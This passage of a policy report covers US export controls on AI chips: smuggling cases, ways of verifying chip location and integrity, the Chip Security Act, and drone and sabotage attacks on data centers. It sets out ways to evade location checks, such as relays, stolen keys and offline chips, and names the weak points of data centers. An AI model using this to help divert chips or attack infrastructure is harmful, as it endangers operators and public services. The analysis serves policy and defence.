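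The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It makes foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way was for a trusted foundry or packager to vouch for the finished chip. National Law Review explains that the November rule removes two such options when the designer or its parent company is in China, certain other restricted countries or one of the five added countries. In those cases, BIS must generally have approved or authorized the designer. A separate provision requires a license to ship restricted AI chips anywhere in the world for a designer without that status. BIS has accepted harm to a friendly country's industry to make another case like Sophgo less likely. According to Holland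 & Knight, the license requirement will immediately disrupt Israeli designers who do not already have approval, since Israel is outside the country groups whose companies can qualify as authorized.

### Whether BIS may regulate renting

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS told cloud companies in earlier guidance that providing computing "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The House passed that bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but in November WilmerHale still described it as proposed. BIS can argue that it is regulating chips and how their owners use them, which export law has long allowed. That argument is strongest when the chips have not yet shipped and weakest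 when a foreign operator bought them years ago and now only sells a service.

BIS also claims that some renting was illegal all along. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered exports to a data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, using more than half of the computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims contestable. They are hard to reconcile with the earlier guidance, and a company that relied on that guidance would have a good defense. The claim may still help BIS get information about past deals from companies that would rather not test it in court.

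### How chips get through

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the indictment, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repackaged some of them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The accused allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool inspectors and used a hair dryer to remove labels from real ones. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

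The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Assuming an eight-chip server costs $300,000, that would be about 13,600 chips, or 18 times what the November rule lets a data center rent to Chinese customers without a license. In a smaller case, a Texas businessman pleaded guilty in October 2025 to his part in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Workers in that scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

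Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, bought at least $2 billion of Nvidia's products within about two years. By October 2025, American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around American export controls, and the Singapore police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it obeyed all applicable laws, including the export controls. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign that chips had gone missing.

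The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, days before the new rule, amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. It also reports that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. Neither the allegation nor the government's wish to list Megaspeed establishes that the company did anything wrong, and Huang's resignation does not show that he broke any export rule or knew that anyone else had. If Megaspeed only rented chips to Chinese customers, the legality of that might have been unclear before November, even to its lawyers.

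The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports mostly by listing companies by name, which a listed company can evade by cheaply setting up a shell company that isn't on the list. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Two months later, as part of the truce with Beijing, it suspended that change until November 9, 2026, unless it chose to extend the pause (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Washington was therefore willing to give up this enforcement for calmer relations, and smugglers could use unlisted subsidiaries during the suspension.

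BIS also has too few staff. In 2025 a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia, the main route for smuggled chips. Congress raised the agency's budget to about $235 million for 2026, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and that money must also cover licensing for every other kind of sensitive technology. The November rule adds thousands of data center customers to check. Location checks built into the chips would reduce this work, and the proposed Chip Security Act would require them.

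### How much computing China has gained anyway

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The $3 billion gap in Malaysian trade records, described earlier, would pay for about 80,000 chips at $300,000 per eight-chip server. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that smugglers moved enough chips to supply several serious AI companies, though far fewer than the millions American companies were buying.

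Huawei is now a bigger source of supply. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate given earlier for its shipments in the last quarter alone, 132,000 H100-equivalents, equals about 165,000 Ascend 910C chips. Kessler's figure was therefore probably too low, unless much of what Huawei shipped came from the TSMC dies it had already obtained. Those dies also make Huawei's own progress look faster than it was. SMIC, which makes Huawei's newer processors, has no EUV machines, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

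Chinese models have stayed closer to the frontier than China's share of the chips would suggest. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models surprised American companies around the start of 2025, and Z.ai's open model, mentioned earlier, is only months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. But DeepSeek trained V3 on legally purchased H800s, so its success is stronger evidence of the loophole in the 2022 rules than of China's ability to manage without American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

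### Do the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Nvidia has argued that the controls hurt the United States. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. On this view, a ban gives Huawei the customers, revenue and engineers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. Chinese programmers also learn to write for Huawei's software instead of CUDA, the Nvidia software on which most AI developers depend, and Huawei could later sell its chips and software together in other countries. Nvidia has billions of dollars of sales at stake, but its argument about software is a good one, because developers seldom change tools without a strong reason and the controls gave Chinese developers such a reason.

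The argument is weaker for the chips themselves. Huawei's output depends on how many good processors SMIC can make and how much high-bandwidth memory Huawei can get, and extra customers do not quickly increase either. China was also trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up its main national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. When Washington reopened sales of the H20, Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it, so selling more American chips may not make China any less determined to do without them.

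H200 sales would also add a lot of computing power in China at once. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei ships about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year. Importing 500,000 H200s would nearly double that supply with chips Chinese engineers already know how to use. In return, Nvidia might keep some Chinese developers loyal for a few more years. That looks like a bad trade for a government that wants to stay ahead in AI, as long as Huawei cannot meet demand. If Huawei could make as many chips as China wanted, the trade would look better, because a ban would cost Nvidia its sales without denying China much.

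How soon that happens depends largely on chipmaking machines. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened American controls on other equipment and on high-bandwidth memory. But Chinese factories kept buying large numbers of older lithography machines, the kind SMIC uses to make Huawei's processors, and China accounted for about 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024.

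The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in spring 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of more chipmaking machines to China and the servicing of those already there. If they refused, Washington would extend its own rules to their companies. The bill faces the same January deadline as the AI OVERWATCH Act. ASML and its Japanese competitors would lose sales, and their governments may resent the pressure, but the bill targets Huawei's main constraint, which is limited access to these machines. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine that generates the right light, but it had not produced a working chip by late 2025. The project's official target for doing so is 2028, though people close to it considered 2030 more realistic.

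## Verifying where chips are and whether they have been altered

An exporter knows where it sent a server, but a year later it usually has only the customer's statement of where the server is. The customer, in turn, relies solely on its suppliers' assurance that nobody changed the hardware or software on the way. Engineers can check both claims, mostly with the help of a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Location checks help enforce export controls, while integrity checks protect a cluster's owner from spying and sabotage.

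### How a delay limits distance

Each of Nvidia's recent data center GPUs contains a private key, a secret number that no other chip has. The chip can sign a message with it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed. The best-known location check adds a stopwatch, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
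2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because the number is new each time, a smuggler cannot replay an old answer. And because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts a ceiling on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − signing time) ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond through air and about 200 through glass fiber. If signing takes no time, a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometers away at light speed, or about 1,000 kilometers through fiber. The 1,500-kilometer figure is a physical limit, but the 1,000-kilometer figure assumes that nobody has built a faster connection than fiber, such as a microwave link, which comes close to light speed.

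Checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies to a landmark server is more useful in places farther from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in a Chinese data center. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark in under a millisecond to prove it was not in China.

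CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers. A signal travels that far through fiber and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so this accuracy would require a nearby landmark and a signing time that is very short or precisely known. Subtracting an assumed signing time is risky because if engineers allow 4 milliseconds and an attacker gets the chip to sign in 1, the chip can be 300 kilometers farther away than it seems.

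Measurement error can only make a chip look farther away than it is, because busy networks and roundabout cables delay its reply. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is only a reason to try again or use another landmark.

### Relays, stolen keys and silent chips

Suppose a smuggler sends a chip to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Kuala Lumpur to relay its messages. The signature would be genuine, and the relay can disguise the chip's internet address. But the detour to Shenzhen and back is about 5,000 kilometers, so the relay can't avoid adding at least 25 milliseconds through fiber.

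A stolen private key is much more dangerous, because an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can use it to sign the replies promptly while the chip works in China. Each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to extract every key separately, but that may not be expensive enough to stop anyone. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel server processors. It needs physical access to the machine, which a smuggler has. The researchers did not extract keys from Nvidia's GPUs, but their result is a reason to doubt that any key will stay secret from a determined owner of the hardware.

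The easiest way to evade the check is to keep the chip offline. Location software does not stop a chip from working, so a smuggled chip can run in China for years without checking in. A missed check-in is therefore a warning sign, but honest operators' chips also miss check-ins when they break, sit in storage or run in air-gapped data centers, which have no outside connection. If 6 percent of chips fail each year, an operator with 10,000 chips has 600 failures a year, and a dishonest operator could report a few hundred smuggled chips as failures. Exporters could prevent most of this by requiring customers to return failed chips.

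A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, judged ping-based checks the most effective and economical method. But the study also noted, according to the Israeli news site ynet, that these checks detect smuggling only after it happens and cannot switch a chip off. By then there may be nobody to punish. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the shell companies that re-export chips disappear. The checks would probably be most useful if sellers held back a customer's second shipment until the checks showed that the chips in the first were in the right place.

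Even a perfect location check can't show who is using the chip. The result for a GPU in Malaysia is the same whether its user is a local bank or a Chinese AI company renting it remotely, so BIS would still need other evidence to enforce its November rule.

### What inspectors can add

Inspectors can visit the sites that pings cannot reach, and they don't have to examine every chip. If a share f of the chips is missing and they look for n chips chosen at random from the sales records, then:

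chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, an inspector who checks for 60 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of detecting it, whether the site should have 5,000 chips or 50,000. The operator must not learn in advance which chips will be checked. Counting servers is not enough, because some could be dummies like those alleged in the Supermicro case. The inspector could instead connect a small device to each selected server and have its chips sign a new random number on the spot, which a dummy cannot do.

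Inspectors also have to know which buildings to visit. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A data center of that size can hold roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 times the November rule's limit on renting to Chinese customers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider older chips much harder to track than new ones, because so few factories make and package new chips. Using Epoch AI's data, they count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Smaller companies are presumably using most of the other 4.5 million, but someone could easily hide a few thousand among them.

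### Tampering between the design and the data center

A chip in the right building may still be unsafe. Someone could have added circuits that leak secrets or make the chip fail on command (a hardware Trojan). They could also have changed the firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware, or attached an extra part to the circuit board.

| Tampering | Where it can enter | Best defense | Main gap |
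|---|---|---|---|
| Altered design | Designer's staff, circuit blocks licensed from other firms, design software | Trusted suppliers and independent design review | Later checks compare the chip with a design that is already bad |
| Altered circuits | Foundry | Taking sample chips apart | Tiny changes on the newest chips |
| Malicious firmware | Vendor's updates, server maker, shipping, repairs | Secure boot and attestation | Stolen signing keys and flaws in the checks |
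| Added component | Board assembly, warehouse, shipping, repairs | Trusted suppliers, X-rays and comparison with a known good board | A few altered boards in a large shipment |

States tamper with hardware in transit. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked described how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment, installed implants and sent it on to the buyers. The evidence for a similar Chinese operation against servers is weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that China had planted tiny chips on Supermicro circuit boards, but Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

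Taking chips apart to check for alterations works fairly well, at least on older ones. In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and a Max Planck institute compared electron microscope images of four chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, which had the smallest features of the four. Current AI processors have much smaller features than that chip.

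Sampling is better at catching changes made to every chip than changes made to a few. A foundry that alters the pattern for a chip alters every copy, so one thorough teardown could reveal the change. But if a spy slips ten altered chips into a shipment of 10,000, the formula above gives only a 26 percent chance of finding one by destroying 300 chips, which would cost about $12 million at the price of a B300. To guard against tampering with a few targeted chips, the money is better spent on controlling who handles the shipment.

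### What secure boot and attestation can prove

Secure boot is a chain of signature checks. The chip's permanent memory holds the vendor's public key or a fingerprint of it. When the chip powers on, it verifies the vendor's signature on the first piece of firmware and only then runs it. That piece checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system.

Attestation lets someone else check which firmware a chip is running. The chip computes a hash, a short value that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes, and signs it together with a random number from the person checking. That person compares the hash with the vendor's list of approved versions. Nvidia sells this as part of confidential computing, which lets customers run sensitive work on a cloud company's machines without trusting its staff.

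Both checks show only that the vendor approved the firmware, which doesn't guarantee that it is safe. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole code-signing certificates from Nvidia, and criminals used them to sign Windows malware. The checks can also have flaws. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described two ways to install modified firmware on the management controllers of some Supermicro servers. These controllers are small computers on the circuit board that let administrators control a server even when it is switched off, so an intruder there is hard to notice or remove.

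Attestation also does little to detect altered hardware. A part that only reads signals on the board leaves the firmware and its hash unchanged, and a processor with a hardware Trojan can sign a normal report. An owner worried about a hostile state needs physical checks as well.

### Chips that stop without a license

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes going beyond detection by building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. These blocks would control simple but essential operations, such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block would hold an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on and falls with use. To refill it, the block generates a random number, an authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the operation it controls.

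A shutdown command might never reach a chip in a shielded room in China, but a chip with this design would stop by itself when no new license arrived. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. The blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal.

Petrie's stated goal is to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. The main opponent is a secret, non-governmental project with perhaps $1 billion to spend. Petrie treats defending against a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds as a more ambitious goal, because the state may have insiders in design or manufacturing or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

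Spending $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips comes to $100,000 each, more than the chips are worth. But if the same $1 billion buys a method that works on every chip, unlocking a million costs only $1,000 each. Petrie proposes making the attacker repeat the work for each chip. Someone editing the circuits with an ion beam would have to make thousands of precise cuts in every chip without damaging nearby logic. This seems sound against physical attacks, but a single design error could still unlock every chip at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block, including some that use no cryptography.

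The authorizer's keys are the greater worry. A thief who copied them could license any chip, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depend on them. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to sign together, and issuing licenses that last for days in case the network fails. Even so, a government that wants to protect its own clusters from sabotage has good reason not to put off-switches in them. The case for off-switches is much stronger for exports, because the seller can accept a risk that falls mainly on the buyer. Foreign buyers may well object to that risk, and they can look for other suppliers.

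| Mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Secure boot and attestation | In data center GPUs on sale |
| Location tracking by the operator | In use at Google, according to Reuters |
| Location tracking for the seller and government audits | In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, soon compulsory for some foreign customers |
| Ping-based verification by independent landmarks | Prototypes on Nvidia's H100 |
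| Embedded off-switches | Design on paper |

Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of the AI chips across its data centers for its own security. This is easier than catching smugglers, because Google owns the buildings and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as optional software for customers to monitor their chips. On November 30, 2026, it announced that some foreign cloud companies specializing in AI would have to use the software, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of the millions in use. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. These measures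 would not find a chip that a smuggler diverted before anyone installed the software, but the missing installation would be a clue that the chip had been diverted.

### The dispute over H20 backdoors

On July 31, 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, in the chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and it claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

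Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that nobody should add them. It said hidden controls would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The government dropped the chip after security researchers and privacy groups objected.

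China has not published technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and it had a commercial reason to steer its companies toward Huawei's chips. But Nvidia could not prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Nvidia's argument is strong against off-switches, since anyone who stole the keys could shut down customers' computing, but much weaker against location checks. The CAIS Action Fund replies that ping software can run openly under the owner's control, cannot read the owner's data and cannot turn anything off. It quotes Nvidia's statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors.

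The industry also objected that the technology did not work yet. Trade associations called it untested and asked for global trials. But Nvidia had described software-based location checks as technically feasible, according to the CAIS Action Fund, and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company had privately admitted it could add tracking. Nvidia now requires some customers to use such software, so it is hard to argue that location checks are impossible. It is still unknown how well they work against people who try to cheat.

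### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the bill that alarmed Beijing, was introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The annual defense bill passed by the House contained nothing comparable, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so supporters worked through the Senate and the final negotiations. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The same package includes the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final defense bill, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress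 has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

Representative Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who introduced the House bill, set out its terms in June in a proposed amendment to the defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Eastland's sources say that the measures changed little in the final negotiations, so the June text is probably a good guide. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips that companies export or move between or within foreign countries. It can choose from a broad menu:

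- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular declarations by an American or otherwise reliable company that it still controls all its chips
- ping-based checks through a landmark server
- any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody diverted the chip

The bill calls these declarations "attestations," but they are statements by a company and need not involve cryptography. An American cloud company could therefore comply without tracking software, and an air-gapped site could rely on inspections.

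An earlier draft, Huizenga's August 2025 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), was stricter. It would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification" and made license holders report credible signs of diversion or tampering. The June 2026 text requires only a reliable way to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and it lets the Commerce Department decide whether companies must report failed checks. The department can also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burden American competitiveness and two other conditions are met.

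The bill's June text provides that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Supporters say that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but this overstates the provision, which leaves the department's other export control powers as they are. After two years, the department may start requiring stronger mechanisms. Foster also plans a separate bill in early 2027 under which chips would need a valid license to run. China's suspicions about the H20 remain unproven, but a foreign buyer could reasonably worry about what Washington will require of later chips.

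*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, criticized an early version for not explaining what would happen if someone broke into the protected part of a chip or faked its location signal. The June text partly addresses this by letting the department demand reports of spoofing and tampering. Another gap is that its requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy servers with untracked chips from an American dealer and export them secretly.

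If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the department will have to send Congress a study of the options by about July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need about ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten more employees could not inspect the world's data centers, so BIS would have to rely mostly on reports from chipmakers and their customers, and use its own inspectors for random visits and to check on chips that have stopped responding.

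## Protecting data centers from drones, missiles and sabotage

Location checks can confirm that the right chips are in the right building, but they don't protect the building from attack. Outside Ukraine, commercial operators could treat a military attack as a remote possibility until 2026. In March that year, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, and in October Ukrainian drones hit three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company.

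### The Gulf strikes

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS, 2026), keeps a public log of failures that covers the attack almost hour by hour. AWS divides each region into availability zones, each with one or more data centers and its own power supply, so that a fire or flood in one zone should leave the others running. The region in the United Arab Emirates has three zones.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, objects struck an AWS data center in one zone and started a fire. The fire department cut off both outside power and the backup generators while it fought the fire. AWS had designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and overnight it did. About 17 hours after the first alert, a second zone began to fail. With two zones down, customers got errors for many of the files they tried to save or read, and nobody could start a new server anywhere in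 the region. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its buildings, and it reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

On the first day, AWS expected repairs to take several hours. On the second it expected at least a day, and by April 30 several months. On September 15 it said it could not restore the data that customers had kept only in the first zone.

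Bahrain fared worse. In March a nearby drone strike, or debris from a downed drone, damaged one AWS site there. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes that failure to another Iranian strike. AWS has given up on recovering data held only in Bahrain and promises its next update for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved because AWS urged them to after the first strike. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, citing Reuters, reports that the outages also disrupted some banks.

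AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". The design assumes that zones fail independently. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous failure in a given year. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is then:

3 × 0.01² ≈ 0.03 percent

That is about once in 3,300 years. But the calculation is useless for predicting attacks by an enemy who knows where the zones are, because anyone who decides to hit one will probably try to hit the others. Two AWS regions lost two zones each within about two months.

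### The strikes on Yandex

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers on September 23. The strikes damaged or destroyed facilities of at least eight companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Ukraine struck back at Yandex's sites in Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on the night of October 10. President Volodymyr Zelensky called the Kaluga strike a tit-for-tat response. The intended target at Sasovo is less certain, because the data center shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies defense companies.

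Yandex lost all or most use of three of its five large data centers in Russia within four days. The websites of Russian Railways and several news outlets failed, and the pizza chain Dodo could not take orders. Yandex restored some of its main services by October 12. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the company had quickly switched key systems to reserve sites it had already prepared.

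The sites also housed three supercomputers that Yandex used to train its AI models: Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo, and Galushkin in Vladimir. There are two accounts of what happened to them.

T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, first said that Ukrainian drone strikes might have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers (UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*), and later said that they had. Yandex cooled its servers directly with outside air, and T-invariant reported that the cooling system drew in soot, which caused short circuits throughout the racks. The outlet expected cleaning to take up to half a year and replacing ruined chips to take years because of sanctions (UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026)).

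Yandex said on October 26 that none of the three supercomputers was damaged, and that it had removed them and was installing them elsewhere, according to UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*. The company gave no date for restarting them, the Russian news site CNews noted.

Yandex had customers and investors to reassure, while T-invariant relied partly on outside specialists. Satellite images published by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty show hits on five of the nine buildings at the Vladimir site and damage to both data halls, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*. The images make it harder to believe that Galushkin escaped entirely, but they can't show the condition of the servers inside. Both accounts may also be true, since a company could call servers undamaged if they only needed cleaning. On either account, Russia's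 best-known AI training machines were out of use for at least two weeks.

These were small machines by current standards. Galushkin had 1,088 Nvidia A100s. The peak speeds in Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* suggest that all three together had about 3,700 A100s, or roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents. A convoy of trucks could carry away the 460 or so servers that hold that many chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site has nearly 600 times as much computing power as the three combined, so its owner could not save it by trucking the servers away.

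### Where a data center is weakest

An attacker could disable a data center by damaging its power supply, without reaching the chips. Electricity for a large site arrives at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and then passes through switches and batteries to the cabinets that hold the chips. The large transformers stand outdoors, are full of flammable oil, and are easy to recognize from the air. A new one can take two years or more to arrive.

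Diesel generators can replace grid power only while their fuel lasts. Alexei Soldatov, who runs the Russian operator DataPro, told the Russian news outlet RBC in 2022 that data centers usually store at least 12 hours of fuel and burn about 300 liters an hour per megawatt. At that rate, a 1.1-gigawatt site like New Carlisle would burn 330,000 liters an hour, so it would need about 4 million liters in storage for the first 12 hours and then about 11 tanker trucks every hour. Few roads near a damaged site could carry that traffic for long, and the trucks would also be targets.

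Cooling gives operators even less time. If the pumps stop while the chips keep working, the time to overheat is roughly:

seconds ≈ mass × heat capacity × temperature rise ÷ power

If an attack disables the cooling plant, a 120-kilowatt cabinet that weighs 1,400 kilograms and has an average heat capacity of 0.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree warms by 30 degrees in about 175 seconds. The chips heat up faster, but they normally slow down or switch off before they are damaged, so the attack will usually stop the work without destroying the hardware.

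Smoke and water can do more lasting damage. Soot conducts electricity and corrodes contacts, so a fire outside the server halls can ruin the machines inside them if the cooling system pulls in outside air. Sprinklers and fire hoses then soak equipment the fire did not reach.

Fiber-optic cables are the remaining weak point. If an attacker cuts the cables, a training run inside one building can continue, but customers lose access to models running there, and a run spread over several sites stops. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October Iran's security chief threatened undersea cables as well as Gulf data centers if fighting resumed.

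### Sabotage in peacetime

In the United States, the more likely attacker is local. Opponents of AI have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data center. Older attacks on the electricity grid better show how much damage a few people can do. In 2013, gunmen with rifles disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and repairs took almost a month. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers for several days.

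A foreign state can prepare sabotage remotely. In 2024 the US government said that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers working for China, had kept access to some American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. It believed the hackers wanted the ability to disrupt these services in a conflict over Taiwan. The American Security Project recounts that the group spent ten months inside the electricity and water utility of Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. In 2023 Iranian hackers took over a controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its staff to run the equipment by hand. A data center with excellent cybersecurity may still depend on a utility like these for its cooling water.

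Attackers could also use the data center to disrupt the power grid. A hacker who controlled the software that assigns jobs to chips could start or stop all the jobs at once, raising or cutting the site's power demand by more than 100 megawatts. Such a swing could cause failures elsewhere on the grid.

Power equipment with remote connections is a related risk. Manufacturers often stay connected to batteries, and to the inverters that convert direct current from batteries and solar panels into grid electricity, so that they can update the software. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. Reuters' sources did not name the manufacturers, and the report does not establish that anyone intended sabotage. But equipment can be switched off remotely.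 In November 2024 someone disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere from China, apparently in a commercial dispute.

Replacing all Chinese equipment would be slow and expensive, since American data centers also buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China. Blocking the equipment's outside connections is much cheaper. Lithuania does this by barring Chinese suppliers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations, whoever made the hardware. A data center operator can do the same by keeping power and cooling controls off the internet, checking deliveries for hidden radios and using control electronics from a trusted supplier. The remaining weakness is malicious firmware that needs no connection, such as code that trips a breaker on a set date.

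### Defenses and what they cost

The cost of an idle cluster is a useful benchmark for spending on defenses. New Carlisle's $35 billion, spread over five years, comes to about $19 million a day, whether or not the site is working. The table compares the main defenses, and its costs are rough judgments except where the text below explains them.

| Defense | What it stops | What can still go wrong | Cost |
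|---|---|---|---|
| Backups elsewhere | Loss of data and model weights | Loss of computing power | Hundreds of dollars a month for a large training run |
| Standby data center | A long loss of service | Attacks on both sites | Up to the price of the first site |
| Spare transformers | A wait of years for a replacement | Hits on other equipment | Perhaps $5 million to $10 million each |
| Separate power and cooling | A single hit that stops the site | Several accurate hits | A few percent of construction |
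| Blast walls and shelters | Fragments and some drones | Heavy missiles | Low around a transformer, high over a server hall |
| Jamming | Drones that need radio or satellite signals | Drones that steer without them | Up to several million dollars a site |
| Interception | Most slow drones | Large salvos | Thousands to millions of dollars a shot |
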